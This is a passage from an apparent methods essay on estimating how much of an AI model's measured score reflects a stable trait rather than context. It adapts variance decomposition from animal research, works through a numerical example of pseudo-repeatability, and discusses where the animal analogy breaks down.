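The animal research suggests a way to measure stability across contexts, although this is an inference from animals and not yet standard practice with models. The researcher tests every model in every context and repeats each combination several times. If all the models see the same contexts, a context that raises every score equally does not affect the comparison, just as equal hunger does not change the order of the mice. The share of variance in the models' average scores that comes from lasting differences is then

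trait share = Vm ÷ (Vm + Vmc ÷ C + Ve ÷ (C × K))

Vm is the variance between models' average scores over all relevant contexts. Vmc is the model-by-context variance, which is large when a context raises some models' scores more than others'. Ve is the residual variance between replies from one model in one context. C is the number of contexts and K is the number of replies in each.

To estimate these variances, the researcher subtracts each context's average across all the models, then compares covariances as in the latent state-trait calculation, treating contexts as occasions and replies as test halves. This requires at least two replies in each context.

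Suppose Vm is 4, Vmc is 3 and Ve is 3, and a researcher can collect 50 replies per model. The last column shows the repeatability the researcher would find by rerunning the whole test in the same contexts.

| Contexts | Replies in each | Trait share | Apparent repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

With 50 replies in one context, the trait share is 4 ÷ (4 + 3 + 0.06), or 0.57. The scores look almost perfectly repeatable, but this is pseudo-repeatability again, because the context has the same effect on every reply. Five replies in each of ten contexts use the same number of replies and raise the trait share to 0.92. One reply in each of 50 contexts raises it slightly more, but the researcher then cannot separate Vmc from Ve.

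The figure of 0.99 is still the right one if a company will only ever use the models in that one context, because the context's effect on each model is then part of what the company wants to predict. It is a mistake to apply the figure to other contexts.

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) applies nearly the same formula to models' preferences, with measuring instruments in place of contexts, and solves it for the number of instruments needed to reach a given reliability. In the invented example, with five replies per context, reaching a trait share of 0.8 requires four contexts, and reaching 0.9 requires nine.

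The stable part of a score can be very small in practice. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines measurements from probes, which detect a property from patterns in a model's internal activity. Only 0.8 per cent of the variance in the reported number came from the model. The usual design, which wraps one text around one set of test items, had a reliability of 0.018. Adding test items without limit would raise this only to 0.021, while adding wrapping texts without limit would raise it to 0.541.

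The formula does not remove response bias, which stays the same across contexts and so counts as part of Vm. Researchers using questionnaires also need to balance ordinary and reversed items. They should check the scores against behaviour, since a high trait share shows only that something about the model is stable.

### Where the comparison with animals fails

A researcher can replay a model's context word for word, but can never return a mouse to exactly the same state. This makes the effect of context easier to measure in models, but it also makes a retest less informative. A mouse retested after a month will usually be in a somewhat different state without anyone planning it, while a model given the same text again will not. If the researcher also turns off the random choice of words, repeatability can approach 1 even if the model's score would be unstable across other contexts.

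There are also few models to sample compared with animals, and many are different sizes or versions of one design and may share training data. Even ten unrelated models would be too few for a precise estimate of Vm. If the researcher knew each model's average exactly and the averages followed a bell curve, an estimate of 4 would still have a 95 per cent interval of about 1.9 to 13. The estimate also depends on which models the researcher includes, since adding a few very small ones could greatly increase it.

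An animal's states, such as hunger, arise in the course of its life, but a researcher usually has to write or select the contexts in which a model is tested. Ten rewordings of one question would produce a small Vmc and an inflated trait share. The formula treats the contexts as a random sample of those in which the result should hold. A score meant for everyday use therefore needs contexts drawn from real conversations, including long and emotional ones, while a score for a programming assistant needs a different sample.

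Even real conversations are hard to reuse, because they contain the replies of the model that took part. If every model continues the same transcript, the comparison is fair, but most models are continuing from replies they might never have written. If each model instead talks with a simulated user, its own replies shape the context, so the researcher cannot give every model the same context. The choice depends on whether the score should describe how a model reacts to a given conversation or how its conversations tend to go.
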